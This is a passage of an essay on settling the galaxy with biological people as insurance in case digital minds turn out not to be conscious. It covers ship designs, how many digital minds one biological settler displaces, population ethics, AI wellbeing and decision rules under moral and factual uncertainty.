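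A smaller crew would reduce the mass, but small closed populations suffer from inbreeding and may not recover from an accident. Published estimates of the crew needed range from 80 people to 44,000. The anthropologist John Moore thought 80 to 150 would be enough to avoid inbreeding for several centuries. But when the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated a crew of 150, it became inbred and shrank to about a third of its size within 200 years. In a later simulation by Marin and the physicist C. Beluffi, 98 people and their descendants stayed healthy for more than 6,000 years, but they had to follow strict rules about who could have children with whom, and the simulation left out mutation and natural selection. The anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated 14,000 to 44,000 because he expected a disaster to strike eventually, and a crew between stars could not get help. Marin and Smith both co-wrote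 *World Ships*, which proposes modules of about 1,000 people each. The crew could close off a module during an epidemic, and planners could add as many modules as they wanted.

Keeping such a crew alive is as big a problem as moving it. Centauri Dreams reviews experiments with closed habitats, which recycle their own air, water and food. Soviet crews lived in them for up to 180 days. Biosphere 2, in Arizona, had serious trouble with carbon dioxide and food production. A Chinese crew stayed for about a year, though perhaps without recycling everything. The ship would also need constant repair. Hein and colleagues calculate that a world ship with 99.99 percent reliability would have to replace about three parts every second. No crew could do that by hand, so the ship would need a sophisticated AI to maintain it. They do not expect the world economy to be able to afford a world ship until some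 time between 2300 and 3000.

The low speed of generation ships may be a worse drawback than their price for a civilisation that wants to insure a large part of the universe. At 1 percent of the speed of light, a ship would take about ten million years to cross the Milky Way, which is short compared with the lifetime of most stars. It would take 250 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and the expansion of the universe would carry most other galaxies out of its reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, and that probes at 99 percent could reach about 4 billion. A hedge that depended on generation ships would therefore be confined to nearby galaxies, while digital settlers spread much further.

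### Growing people on arrival

A seed ship has no living passengers. Its machines build a habitat from local rock and ice, then produce the first generation of settlers there. They could start with frozen embryos, as Crowl and colleagues proposed in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck* (2012). Or they could start with genetic data stored on a computer, turn it back into DNA, and put that into a living cell. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes embryos as the nearer prospect and stored data as the more advanced one.

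Genomes stored as data would probably survive a long journey better than frozen embryos. Frozen cells cannot repair the radiation damage they accumulate, so embryos would need shielding as well as cooling for the whole trip. A computer can carry many copies of each genome and correct errors by comparing them.

Genomes would also add almost no mass to the payload. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an experiment that stored data in DNA at a density of 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. A human genome is roughly 6 billion bits, so a gram could hold about 100 billion genomes. Adding the genomes of 10 billion different people to the 30-gram probe would increase the payload by a tenth of a gram. If the probe travelled at half the speed of light and braked with a fission rocket, this would add roughly 100 kilograms to the launch mass of about 31 tons.

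If the technology works, biological settlers would cost little more to launch than digital ones, because both kinds of colony would travel as information with a small set of tools and get nearly all their mass at the destination.

The tools might turn out to be much heavier than 30 grams, since they would have to make wombs and nurseries as well as computers. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that powers launches to every galaxy in reach. With 30-gram payloads and rockets for braking, the launches use between half an hour and six hours of the swarm's output, depending on the type of rocket. With 500-ton payloads, they use between about 900 and 11,400 years of output, which is still a tiny fraction of the five billion years for which the Sun will keep shining steadily.

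Another advantage of seed ships over ships full of people is that a civilisation can accept losing some. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed so that one could be expected to arrive. A fast world ship would face the same danger, as *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) points out, and nobody would send 40 shiploads of people if only one was expected to arrive.

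Digital passengers may not be lighter than biological ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, Hein (2016) estimated that a probe running a single mind with the computing power of a human brain would weigh 260 tons with the technology he expected by about 2050. That includes 40 tons of computers, 100 tons of solar cells, 100 tons of radiators for waste heat, and 20 tons for everything else. He allows roughly 100 tons for each person on a crewed ship, although he expected computers to become the lighter option within this century. The digital mind is heavier in this comparison because it brings all its hardware from home. A digital colony could instead send a small factory and build its computers after landing.

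Hein and colleagues ranked ways of moving people between stars. Seed ships and ships carrying brain emulations tied on mass, travel time, energy and development cost, and world ships came last on all four. Ships with hibernating adults did better than world ships, but by 2020 no one had achieved the required kind of hibernation for even an hour. Seed ships came last on one important measure, the transfer of knowledge, because the first children would have no adults to teach them.

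### What nobody has shown to be possible

Digital settlement already requires a machine that can land on an unfamiliar asteroid and build an industry from its material, which nobody has made yet. A seed ship needs the same machine, so its additional risk comes from the steps that turn its cargo into healthy adults.

To create settlers from stored data, machines would have to synthesise a complete human genome without serious errors and get it working in a cell that can develop. Frozen embryos would avoid this step but would still need an artificial womb, and no human has yet gone from fertilisation to birth outside a body. The children would also need the microbes that live in and on every human body, and Hein and Baxter note that researchers do not understand well how a child acquires them. A sterile planet would supply none, so the ship would have to make them, along with the crops and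 whatever else the colony's ecology required.

Raising the first generation may be harder than producing it. Crowl and colleagues thought that androids with good language skills could replace parents. Hein and Baxter suspect that this is too optimistic, because we do not fully know what other people contribute to an infant's development. They discuss deaf children in Nicaragua who invented their own sign language in the 1970s, which suggests that children can create part of a culture by themselves, but those children had families. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that infants left without adults would develop pathologically and that the group would die out. Machines have become fluent in conversation since 2018, but nobody knows whether a child with only machines for company would grow up healthy, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to find out.

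Failure at this stage could be worse than a wasted launch, because a method that produced damaged, unhappy people at millions of stars would be a catastrophe. The hedge is valuable only if the settlers' lives are worth living. A civilisation could reduce this risk by trying the method close to home, where adults could step in. It could also send a small adult crew with each cargo of genomes. The crew would only have to be large enough to raise the first children, since the stored genomes would provide the genetic variety, but the ship would again need life support.

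### How many digital minds one biological person displaces

A colony growing at 2 percent a year would go from 1,000 people to 10 billion in about 800 years, which is short compared with the lifetime of a star. After that, energy probably limits the population. If so, *R* is the power needed to support one biological person divided by the power needed to run one digital mind. Published estimates of both vary enormously.

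In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ (ten billion) biological people. He then takes an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and divides it by the 10¹⁷ that a human brain performs. This gives 10²⁵ digital minds per star, so *R* is 10²⁵ divided by 10¹⁰, or 10¹⁵.

The two figures assume different amounts of resources, however. Ten billion is about the number of people the Earth will soon hold, and the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, while the figure for digital minds assumes they use all of it. Bostrom meant the figures as two cautious estimates of what is lost when settlement is delayed, not as a comparison of efficiency, and he went on to argue that safety matters more than speed.

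The estimates in *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) allow a fairer comparison. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. If the Earth can support 11 billion people and habitats throughout the solar system use sunlight equally well, the Sun could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people. Newberry assumes that each digital mind needs 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and that digital minds get 1 percent of the Sun's output, which is enough for 10²³ of them. The ratio is only 5,000, but the digital minds are using a hundredth of the energy. The Sun's full output would support 10²⁵ of them, making *R* between half a million and a million, depending on the rounding, or roughly 10⁶.

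Bostrom and Newberry use different methods but reach about the same number of digital minds per star. Bostrom's 10²⁵ works out to about 40 watts per mind, close to Newberry's 20. Nearly all of the difference between an *R* of 10¹⁵ and an *R* of 10⁶ therefore comes from where the biological people live. People on one planet leave almost all of their star's energy unused, whereas people in habitats all around the star can use it.

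In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many lives the whole accessible universe could support over its future. Newberry quotes the totals as 10³⁵ biological lives and 10⁵⁸ digital ones, which would make *R* 10²³. The two totals again assume different conditions. For the biological total, Bostrom assumed that one star in ten has a habitable planet, with a billion people on it for a billion years. For the digital total, he assumed computers that run on the energy of every star throughout its life and use close to the least energy that physics allows for ordinary computing. Each mind would then need a few thousandths of a watt. Bostrom added that the biological total could be about 10⁴³ if people lived inside large rotating cylinders in space, which would reduce *R* to 10¹⁵. Newberry warns that Bostrom did not intend the original totals as a rule for converting biological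 lives into digital ones.

Biological people could also manage with much less energy than Newberry allows. Dividing the Sun's output among 2 × 10¹⁹ people gives each almost 20 million watts. The share is this large because Newberry in effect gives everyone some sunlit ocean and desert as well as farmland. Hein and colleagues report a calculation by Marin's group that 0.45 square kilometres of artificial land could feed 500 people on a ship, or 900 square metres per person. Lighting that area as brightly as average ground on Earth, at about 200 watts per square metre, takes 180,000 watts, about a hundredth of Newberry's allowance. People need energy for other things too, but food is probably the largest use.

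The next table combines these assumptions. The values of *R* are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| How the biological people live | People per star | *R* if a digital mind uses 20 watts | *R* if computers come close to the physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On one Earth-like planet, with the rest of the star's energy unused** | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| **In habitats, with as much sunlight per person as on Earth** | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
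| **In habitats that use only the light they need for farming** | 2 × 10²¹ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

There may not be enough building material to reach the bottom row. At 100 tons per person, as on the torus world ship, 2 × 10¹⁹ people would need about a third of the Earth's mass. A hundred times as many would need more than thirty Earth masses, and the solar system's four rocky planets total only two. Most of the torus's mass is radiation shielding, so builders could perhaps use hydrogen from the giant planets instead of rock. If they could not, the bottom row would shrink to about 10²⁰ people per star, and *R* in the 20-watt column would be about 10⁵.

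*R* could also be much lower if computers improve less than these estimates assume. Hein thought that running a mind as powerful as a human brain might take between a million and 100 billion watts, depending on how long past trends in computing continue. He designed his probe around 100 million watts. At that level, a biological person in either kind of habitat would need less power than a digital mind, so *R* would be below 1 and digital settlers would lose their main advantage. But Hein assumed that a brain performs 10²⁰ operations per second, a thousand times Bostrom's figure, and a real brain runs on about 20 watts. A civilisation that could settle the galaxy would probably have computers at least as efficient as a brain.

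Newberry's figure for the biological population of the Milky Way is misleading and should not be used to calculate *R*. Newberry gives 10²⁵ biological people and 10³⁴ digital ones, which seems to make *R* 10⁹. The digital figure is the number per star multiplied by 10¹¹ stars, but the same multiplication gives 2 × 10³⁰ biological people, about 200,000 times the published number. The mistake carries over into Newberry's biological estimate for the other galaxies. The figures for a single star are unaffected.

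### What ten million stars would buy

Suppose a civilisation gives biological settlers 0.01 percent of the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars, or ten million stars, so that the hedge share *s* is 0.0001. With 10¹⁰ people at each star, 10¹⁷ biological people could be alive at once, more than ten million times the Earth's present population. In exchange, the civilisation gives up 0.01 percent of the galaxy's digital capacity, which at 10²⁵ minds per star is 10³² of a possible 10³⁶ digital minds.

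The hedge in this example gives up only one ten-thousandth of what the civilisation could have had, even though each biological person takes the place of 10¹⁵ digital minds. If *D* is the number of digital minds that all the resources could support, the hedge gives up *s* × *D* digital minds and supports *s* × *D* / *R* biological people. The fraction of digital capacity given up is always *s*, so a lower *R* means that the same sacrifice supports more people. If the settlers built habitats around their ten million stars instead of living on one planet at each, there would be 2 × 10²⁶ of them, and the hedge would give up no more digital minds.

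Transport hardly adds to the resources needed, even if growing people on arrival proves impossible. A torus world ship with its propellant weighs 60 million tons. Ten million of them would have about two-millionths of the mass of Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg already propose to take apart for solar collectors. Ten million Wet World ships would use about a third of Mercury's mass.

A civilisation could also let biological people and digital minds share each star. A planet like the Earth intercepts about half a billionth of its star's light, and digital minds could use the rest. If every star in the galaxy had one such planet, or an artificial substitute, 10²¹ biological people could live on them, and the galaxy's digital capacity would fall by about half a billionth. That is ten thousand times as many people as in the first example, with less than a hundred-thousandth of the reduction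 in digital capacity. But the biological people would have no star of their own, and at every star they would depend on digital neighbours who had two billion times as much energy and could always find a use for their planet.

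## What the outcomes are worth on different views of population and welfare

The case for sending settlers as insurance depends on the value judgements that a galaxy of unconscious machines would be a terrible waste and that adding biological people would improve it. Philosophers who work on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, dispute both judgements, though many people find them obvious. On some of these philosophers' views, a civilisation would have no reason to send settlers.

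### Lives that never begin

On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of everyone's welfare, so every extra life worth living makes the world better. Habitats around every star in the Milky Way could hold about 2 × 10³⁰ biological people at once. If unconscious machines take all the stars, none of those people will ever live, which is an enormous loss on this view. Each star reserved for biological settlers as a hedge recovers part of that loss, and an additional star is worth just as much however many are already reserved.

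The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. A planner could create the larger population in practice by packing ever more settlers into ever smaller habitats. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, doesn't think this refutes the total view, because every rival view has some unwelcome implication too.

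One rival is the average view, on which only average welfare matters. Unconscious machines have no welfare, so they don't affect the average. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If ten billion people at a time lived hundred-year lives on Earth for another billion years, they would add 10¹⁷ lives, and the average would depend almost entirely on their welfare. Settlers at other stars could hardly change it unless their lives were much better or worse than life on Earth. On this view, one flourishing planet is nearly as good as a flourishing galaxy, so the hedge is close to pointless.

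On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome's argument for part of this view, that if a person had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. On this view, an empty galaxy wrongs or deprives no one. The hedge therefore loses its benefit, but also most of its downside, because the digital minds it displaces would never have existed either.

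That leaves the interests of people who already exist. If uploads feel nothing, destructive uploading kills everyone who chooses it. Biological settlers at another star would not help these people, but a scanning method that left the brain alive would, and so would a firm right to refuse uploading.

Gottlieb rejects the strict view and gives an example against it. Suppose ten people exist in one outcome and all have severe nausea, while ten different people exist in another and only five have it. The second outcome seems better, though it is better for nobody. A moderate person-affecting view gives new happy lives some value, but less than it gives to equal benefits for existing people. Even a heavy discount makes little difference with numbers this large. If each new life counts for only a thousandth as much as an existing one, 10¹⁷ settlers still count for as much as 10¹⁴ existing people,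 more than ten thousand times the number now alive.

Many people also believe that we have a strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but no reason to create one just because they would be happy. On this asymmetric view, happy settlers add no value and unhappy ones make things worse, so the hedge can only do harm. Negative utilitarians reach similar conclusions because they give suffering special weight. In the strongest version, only suffering counts, so a galaxy of unconscious machines is about as good as any could be. In another version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can make up for the worst agony, such as burning alive, and among 10¹⁷ settlers somebody would almost certainly suffer that much.

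The mildest suffering-focused view gives suffering more weight than happiness. To find out how much more, Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment from David Althaus in which you decide how many people would have to live happily in a utopia for you to create it, if 100 others there would suffer extremely. Someone who answers "a million" requires ten thousand happy people for each one who suffers extremely, and so should welcome biological settlers only if fewer than about one in ten thousand would suffer that much. Gottlieb expects technology to improve the balance, partly because much suffering, such as that of farmed animals, is a by-product of producing something else cheaply.

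Someone worried about suffering might prefer biological settlers to digital ones even if digital minds are conscious. If digital minds are as likely to suffer as people are, giving a star to biological people divides the number of possible victims by *R*, though leaving the star empty would be better still on this view.

### Whether a mind that feels nothing can have a good life

All of this assumes that a mind without experience has no welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject this assumption in *AI Wellbeing*. They discuss language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In one experiment, set in a simulated town of such agents called Smallville, one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories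 of desire, an agent that acts like this wants to hold a party, whether or not it feels anything.

Only some theories of welfare are about feelings. Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well if people get what they want, and objective-list theorists that it goes well if it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. One objection to hedonism uses the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user unlimited pleasure but no further contact with the real world. Many people think that a life inside it would be worse than an ordinary one. If they are right, something besides experience helps make a life good, and an unconscious mind might have it.

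Defenders of a consciousness requirement can accept this and still insist that only a conscious being can benefit from getting what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with a series of cases. They imagine a zombie whose desires are satisfied and whose projects succeed, then give it one permanent experience, a blank white visual field. If its successes didn't benefit it before, they hardly seem to start doing so now. Replacing the white field with constant mild pleasure doesn't seem to make those successes benefit it either.

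The cases are persuasive against the idea that any consciousness at all is enough to turn success into welfare, but weaker against the idea that the agent has to feel drawn to what it wants. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined having a disposition to turn on every radio he saw, without finding anything attractive about it. Turning on another radio would do him no good. An unconscious machine's desires might all be like that. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a desire could count as genuine attraction if it came from the agent's normal reasoning about its basic goals, and a machine can reason in that way. But this explains what is missing in the radio case only if the missing thing isn't a feeling, which is the point in dispute.

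Gottlieb, by contrast, holds that only beings capable of consciousness can be better or worse off. He thinks this explains why people argue about the moral status of simple organisms, early fetuses and AI, whose consciousness is in doubt. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed also doubted that computers could have welfare without experience, though Caviola and Saad add that the answers took little account of the existing literature. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that digital minds might have few conscious experiences but strong desires, so people could agree completely about what the future will contain but disagree about how much welfare is in it.

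If unconscious minds can have welfare, there may be no loss for biological settlers to insure against. Let *f* be the welfare of one unconscious digital mind as a fraction of the welfare of one biological person. If each biological person displaces *R* digital minds, those minds together have *f* × *R* times that person's welfare. When *R* is 10⁶, their total is greater than the person's as long as *f* is more than one in a million. On a theory that counts unfelt achievement as even a little welfare, sending biological settlers would therefore reduce total welfare, even if no digital mind were conscious.

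On the same theories, unconscious lives can also go badly. A galaxy of machines whose strongest desires were always frustrated could be worse than an empty one, so even someone who cared only about preventing harm would have to care how the machines lived.

### Whether the settlers would have good lives

For people who count biological lives as a gain, those lives must also be good. Conditions would probably be hardest on a generation ship. Levy points out in *Wäre es unmoralisch, ein Generation Raumschiff zu senden?* ("Would it be immoral to send out a generation ship?") that the children born on board would have to become the next crew. They might get better food, medicine and schooling than many children on Earth. But they could not choose a life of religious withdrawal, or even train as a chef once the ship had enough chefs, and they would be under heavy pressure to have children. Levy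 compares them with Amish children in the United States, whose parents may take them out of school early. Unlike adults in an Amish community, however, nobody could leave the ship.

Schwartz (2018), in *Worldship Ethics*, concludes that nobody should launch a worldship unless its passengers would have educational, vocational and reproductive freedom. This would rule out the smallest crews, such as Marin and Beluffi's 98 people, who depended on strict breeding rules. Levy thinks a ship big enough for a whole complex society would solve the problem, but he considers it unrealistically expensive. It may not be too expensive for a civilisation that can take Mercury apart.

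Gottlieb is less troubled by lost liberties, because many of the freedoms we expect depend on circumstances on Earth. He argues that even if two billion people on Venus had chronic breathing problems and half a million on Mars were sicker still, most reasonable moral theories would favour settling both planets so long as those lives were worth living. Umbrello and Balistreri, in *Human Enhancement and Reproductive Ethics on Generation Ships*, set a higher standard. They argue that a life barely worth living could stop being worth living after the slightest setback, and that parents who volunteered for hardship have no right to impose it on their children. They would allow births on board only if the children could expect good lives. They recommend genetic enhancement as one way to protect the children from radiation and other dangers, though it would do less about their lack of choice.

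No child consents to being born anywhere, and conscious digital minds would not have consented to being created either, so the lack of consent does not by itself favour sending machines. Danger may be a stronger objection to sending biological settlers. According to *The Moral Status of the Trip* (2024), an irreparable disaster on the way is much more likely than a voyage on which every generation stays safe and the last one arrives.

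Seed ships carry embryos, so no one has to live through the voyage, but machines must raise the first children. Szocik (2021), in *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive*, argues that growing settlers from embryos raises ethical problems that sending adults does not. He objects, among other things, that people with no living link to earlier generations would not really continue humanity. This matters little for the hedge, because settlers who had never heard of Earth would still be conscious, but there is more reason to worry about whether they would be happy.

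Edwards replies in *Space ectogenesis* (2021) that the children would grow up on something like a farm, with animals, parent-like androids and many other children. Telescopes would have identified a suitable planet, and engineers would have tested every stage on Earth. If the first children developed badly, the machines could postpone further births until they found the cause. Postponement is a good safeguard for later children, but it does nothing for the first. The tests are harder to defend, because they would themselves be experiments on children.

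Balistreri (2023), in *Human Extinction, Artificial Womb and Intelligent Machines*, argues that we must also consider the interests of all the generations that could follow the first. Those generations would vastly outnumber the founders, and most of them would grow up in a large and varied society. On the total view, their good lives would easily outweigh any bad childhoods among the founders. But a thousand founders at each of ten million stars would make ten billion children, more than the number of people alive today, and people who refuse to offset one person's misery with another's happiness will not accept this reasoning.

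Edwards would also introduce many animal species before any humans, partly to check that the planet is safe. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* makes a strong case against this. Most sentient wild animals die young, often from hunger, disease or injury. Pain is also effective at keeping animals away from danger, so evolution would probably favour it on a new planet as it has here. Accepting this argument does not commit anyone to killing the wild animals on Earth, just as refusing to conceive a child one intends to abandon does not commit anyone to killing orphans. There is only weak evidence for the reply that nature may contain more pleasure than suffering, and people could hardly undo a biosphere once it had spread across a planet.

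Settlers could survive without wilderness, though, by growing crops in artificial habitats with no wild animals. Gottlieb expects that the difficulty of keeping livestock in space would encourage them to grow meat from cells. Habitats would also hold far more people per star than a planet, so even a planner who did not care about animals would have reason to prefer habitats.

### Conscious machines treated as empty

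A civilisation could also make the opposite mistake and treat conscious, suffering digital minds as if they were not conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that this error may have worse consequences than treating machines as conscious when they are not. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the public to underestimate how much welfare digital minds could have. They disagreed about whether that welfare would be positive overall, but leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Those who feared it would be negative mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who ignored welfare.

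Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the risk of harming digital minds that may be conscious to being offered ten dollars to press a button that will torture the person in a video, who has a 10 percent chance of being real and a 90 percent chance of being a robotic dummy. Pressing the button is clearly wrong. A planner who thinks a digital mind has a 90 percent chance of feeling nothing therefore has reason both to send biological settlers and to treat the digital ones well.

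Biological settlers would do almost nothing to prevent suffering among digital minds. In the ten-million-star example, the rest of the galaxy could still hold nearly 10³⁶ digital minds. If one in a million of those were in misery, there would be about 10³⁰ victims, or ten trillion for every biological settler. Preventing that would require designing digital minds to have good lives, watching them for signs of distress, and giving them legal protection before anyone was sure they needed it. The hedge could even make their treatment worse, if people who had reserved stars for "real" human beings came to regard digital minds as equipment.

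## Whether the doubt is about facts or about values

Someone who regards digital minds as equipment may believe that they feel nothing, or that machines do not matter whatever they feel. Doubt about the first belief is factual uncertainty, and doubt about the second is moral uncertainty. Most philosophers accept a standard method for factual uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. They disagree much more about moral uncertainty, and some of the rules they have proposed for it would reserve stars for biological settlers where the standard method would reserve none.

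Many people who worry about an unconscious galaxy probably have doubts about both facts and values. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list four things we may never know: whether welfare requires consciousness, whether hedonism is the right theory of welfare, whether the correct version of hedonism is about felt pleasure, and whether an AI can feel pleasure. Only the last is about machines, while the first three are about what makes a life good and couldn't be answered by examining a computer.

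Two hypothetical planners, Ruth and Omar, each see a 20 percent chance that an all-digital galaxy would be worthless. Ruth is certain that only conscious beings matter, and she is 80 percent confident that digital minds are conscious. Omar is certain that digital minds feel nothing, but he is 80 percent confident that a mind can have a good life without feeling anything, for instance by getting what it wants. Whether they should settle the galaxy in the same way depends on whether doubt about facts and doubt about values call for the same rule.

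### If the doubt is factual

A happy biological settler's life is the same whether or not computers can be conscious, so its worth is the same too. Ruth can therefore measure every outcome on one scale. If *R* is a million and she is 80 percent confident that digital minds are conscious, the digital lives given up for one biological life have an expected value of 800,000 biological lives. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, would send only digital settlers unless *p* was below one in a million.

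A moral parliament would not change this. In a moral parliament, each moral theory a person finds plausible gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Ruth's 20 percent doubt would not give biological settlers a fifth of the seats, because delegates represent moral theories and "digital minds are not conscious" is a factual claim. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), each theory averages over the factual possibilities before any bargaining starts. Ruth's doubt is then already part of every delegate's calculation, and her total utilitarian delegates do not ask for a hedge.

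Any hedge has to come from other delegates. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives the example of a risk-averse moral theory that prefers a certain outcome worth 0.4 to a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 1. That much risk aversion would not be enough to support a hedge here. With *R* at a million, a theory that only gave bad outcomes extra weight would have to treat an 80 percent chance of success as less than one in a million. A theory on which each additional life adds less value than the one before would support a hedge more readily, because the first few billion conscious people would count for far more than the last few billion.

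Under the most cautious theories, an option is only as good as its worst possible outcome, so every star should go to biological people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cannot include these theories in their model, because it assumes that each theory maximises expected value under factual uncertainty. They say they do not know how to relax that assumption.

Other delegates might want biological settlers because they value the survival of the human species or of living things in general. They would ask for some stars even if *p* were 1, so their reason for sending settlers would not really be insurance.

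### If the doubt is moral

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards charitable grants. He is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, and the table shows how good each would be under each theory.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
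| **Cash for poor communities** | 10 | 10 |
| **Leaflets promoting veganism** | 20 | 0 |
| **Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans, with some harm to animals** | 15 | 9 |
| **Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals** | −50 | 0 |

Abdullah has no doubt that rats are sentient. His two theories differ only over whether rats have moral status, and no experiment on rats could settle that. Eradicating the disease looks like a reasonable compromise, since it scores three-quarters of the maximum on one theory and nine-tenths on the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the migraine research, which is not a serious contender, to argue that a hopeless application should not affect the choice among the rest.

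Omar's position is like Abdullah's. Under one of his theories, any mind that has desires matters, and under the other, only minds that feel do. He is certain that digital minds feel nothing, so delegates of the second theory see no value in a digital colony and want every star for biological people, even if they are not averse to risk. They have a fifth of the seats, and how many stars they would get depends on the bargaining rule. Ruth's parliament, by contrast, has no such delegates.

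Other rules would treat Ruth and Omar alike. One is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option that one's moral theories favour most strongly on average, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare this rule with bargaining in a small example. Two options each have an equal chance of scoring 2 or 1. The first option's score depends on a fact, so each of two moral theories gives it an average of 1.5. The second option's score depends on which theory is right, because one theory gives it 2 and the other gives it 1. Both options have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, but a bargaining rule tends to favour the first. Bargaining is therefore more cautious about moral risk than about factual risk, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this counts against it.

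It also gives people a reason to describe factual doubts as moral ones, which is easy to do by accident. Another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's characters, Heiyau, is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering. This looks like fanaticism, in which a very improbable hypothesis controls a decision because so much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test whether bargaining would restrain her by treating concern for insects as the verdict of a separate moral theory with very low credence. But her doubt is about a fact, whether insects are sentient. If that doubt went into each theory's own average, as the rest of their model requires, every total utilitarian theory that counted all sentient creatures equally would support her, and only delegates of other theories could restrain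 her.

Ruth could hedge in the same way by treating "only conscious beings matter, and computers are never conscious" as a moral theory and giving it a fifth of the seats. Similarly, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divides its money among "worldviews" that combine moral and factual positions, according to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant. There may be good practical reasons for this, but arguments about moral uncertainty support only the moral part of the division.

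### Whether a human life counts the same in both theories

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale for different moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think the scale is obvious when two theories differ only over who counts. They imagine a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, with each animal worth half a human on the all-species theory. If a human is worth 1 on both theories, the world is worth 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the all-species theory. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would conclude that the world contained more value than they had thought, which seems right. Some philosophers would instead adjust the theories so that each has the same amount at stake. The world would then be worth 100 on both theories, but the 100 humans would be worth only 20 on the all-species theory. MacAskill and colleagues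 think it would be odd if coming to care about animals meant caring less about people.

Lloyd does not find their comparison obvious. Treating a person badly for the benefit of animals is always wrong on the humans-only theory but not on the all-species theory, so the two do not really agree about humans. One could argue that human welfare matters less on the all-species theory because it is not the only thing that matters. Lloyd sees no principled way to choose between these interpretations, and concludes that the strength of moral reasons can be compared only within a theory.

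MacAskill and colleagues' reading of this example is more natural, because two theories can assign the same value to a person and still differ on what may outweigh it. Lloyd's objection is stronger when the theories differ in structure, such as when one is based on rights and the other on total welfare.

The choice of scale could decide which settlers are sent. Suppose a planner has 60 percent credence in a theory that counts only biological minds and 40 percent in one that counts all minds, and *R* is a million. If a human life is worth the same on both theories, a planner who maximises expected choiceworthiness sends only digital settlers, because the second theory has about a million times as much at stake. If the planner instead scales the theories to have equal stakes, they send only biological settlers. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2019) warns against arguing straight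 from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, because people can reasonably accept different comparisons between theories. Ruth does not have this problem, because she has only one moral theory.

### Whether the two kinds of doubt need different rules

MacAskill and colleagues argue that how we act on a doubt should not depend on its subject. Nobody thinks doubts about biology need their own decision theory, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for ethics. It can make sense to act on a probability even when the truth could not have been otherwise, although a critic might say that moral truths have no chances to weigh for that reason. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been otherwise, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Similarly, it makes sense to act on a probability that substrate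 independence is true, though its truth or falsity may also be something that could not have been otherwise.

They also imagine a woman called Sophie who is deciding whether to eat chicken. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she doubts that chickens have certain experiences or doubts that those experiences would make them persons. If the two doubts called for different rules, she might have to spend a great deal to find out which one she had before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd. It is equally hard to tell which kind of doubt many people have when they feel that an upload is "only a machine", and the future of a fifth of the galaxy could depend on the answer.

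Rosenqvist (2024), reviewing William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*, supports the same conclusion with a story about neighbours who wanted to kill some friendly rats. The neighbours would not have put down poison that had a 0.1 percent chance of killing a child. Rosenqvist thinks that killing a creature with a 0.1 percent chance of having moral standing is just as problematic as taking a 0.1 percent risk of killing one that has it.

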